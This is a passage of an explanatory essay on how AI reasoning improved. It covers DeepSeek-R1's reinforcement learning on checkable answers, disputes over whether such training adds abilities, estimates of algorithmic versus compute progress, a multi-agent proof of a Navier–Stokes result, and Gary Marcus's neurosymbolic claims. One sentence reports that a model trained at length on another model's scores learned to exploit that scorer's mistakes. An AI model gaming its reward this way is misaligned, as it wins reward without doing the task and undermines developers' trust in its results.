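For each question, mostly in mathematics or programming, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code on test cases, and gave the attempt a reward *r*. Training used each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others:

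$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format, which this example leaves out.)

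After 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions had grown much longer, and it had started to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often.

DeepSeek had added no parameters or pretraining text, so scaling in the usual sense cannot explain this improvement. But the method depends on a good pretrained model, because if all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 1.6% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand.

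Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can bring it out. They noted that their model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code. It also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned some of its reasoning patterns from those answers.

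Researchers still dispute whether this training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after it, and allowed each many attempts at every problem. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on one attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the original models, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the trained ones, which suggests that the training had mostly taught the models to choose solutions they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia then reported that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that could solve problems the originals never solved,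 however many attempts they had.

The two results are compatible if short training mainly improves reliability and longer training can do more. The distinction between better reliability and a new ability also matters less for long problems, because a gain in reliability would look like a new ability to somebody who sees only the finished solutions. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 100-step solution without error about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time.

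Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek had to use a second model to score the answers. Guo and colleagues found that long training on these scores taught the first model to exploit the second's mistakes, so they limited that part of the training to a few hundred steps.

### Dividing the credit

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much of the progress came from more computation and how much from better methods. Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. In 2024 they estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, but they found that growth in computation had contributed more to the progress than better methods had.

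GPT-4 came out about 34 months after GPT-3. If the halving time was eight months, better methods were worth a 19-fold increase in compute over that period, while compute itself grew about 67-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. Across the interval for the halving time, the contribution of better methods could have been anywhere from 5-fold to 110-fold, so they might have contributed much less than compute or somewhat more. The analysis also measured only how well models predict text, which leaves out most of what human ratings and rewards for correct answers contribute.

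Some methods help only large models, which makes it hard to divide the credit between scaling and those methods. Suppose a small model scores 5% on math word problems whether or not it writes out the steps, while a large one scores 20% without the steps and 55% with them. The total gain is 50 points. If developers enlarge the model first, size seems to account for 15 points and the written steps for 35. If they add the steps first, the steps seem to contribute nothing and size accounts for all 50. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single right answer to how much of the gain came from scaling.

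In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the field's improvements on small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The largest contribution came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. The benefit of that change grew with the amount of computation, so it would have been much smaller if models had not been scaled up.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

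Recent systems also spend far more computation on each problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

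The system consisted of many agents, copies of a model that work through a task over many steps. They could run code, read a stored copy of the web and message others in their group. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set them to work on the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

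Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents had produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem, more than 40% of the number OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

None of that computation went into training, so it is not the kind of scaling people argued about in 2020. It is closer to what Sutton called search in *The Bitter Lesson*.

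OpenAI says it decided to attempt these problems partly because of a "step change" in a new internal model, which it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It has not published a run with the same number of agents and a weaker model, or one with the new model working alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the tools and teamwork added. People also contributed by choosing which problems to pursue and when to share results.

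Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a separate dispute over credit, involving unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

### Whether Marcus's hybrid won

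Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that OpenAI and xAI had turned in 2025 to combining neural networks with symbols, an approach their field had long dismissed. Both companies' models could write and run programs while working on an answer. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for the hybrid approach again in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

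He has a point, and he has not loosened his definition of a hybrid to make it. In 2020 he wanted systems that could apply the same operation to any value of a variable, as ordinary programs do. He already counted Google Search as a hybrid, as well as AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. By that standard, agents that run code and check their proofs in Lean are hybrids too.

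The main reply is that these additions work only with a large pretrained model. Python has existed since 1991 and Lean since 2013, but GPT-2 could not have used either to solve a hard problem, because it could not write the necessary program or state the theorem. Between 2020 and 2026 the networks improved far more than the symbolic tools did. Written reasoning and rewards for correct answers also required a model that was already capable. Marcus had doubted that a transformer could supply the input for a reasoning program, but GPT-6 Astra did so when it translated the Navier–Stokes proof for Lean.

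Some of the largest gains in reasoning also came without symbolic tools. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME without using a calculator or running code. During training, a conventional program had marked its answers right or wrong, which Marcus's supporters could count as symbolic help, but the program did no more than that, and the network had to find the reasoning itself.

The published accounts of InstructGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and the Navier–Stokes run do not mention the other parts of Marcus's plan, such as a large store of built-in knowledge or explicit records of each person and object. The evidence supports a modest version of the hybrid view, that networks should hand exact calculation and checking over to programs. It counts against the stronger version, that systems could not reason well until researchers built in knowledge and models of the world. Marcus can still say that today's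 systems are not robust in his sense. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a belief about a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, which he subtitled "Always read the fine print".

Some supporters of scaling also doubted that it would be enough. In his 2022 exchange with Marcus, Scott Alexander gave a 66% chance that the first generally intelligent AI would not include the kind of neurosymbolic parts Marcus proposed. But he gave only a 40% chance that it would need no major new idea beyond such things as sensors and room for longer inputs. Whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers counts as a major new idea is debatable, since it changes how developers train the network but not how they build it.
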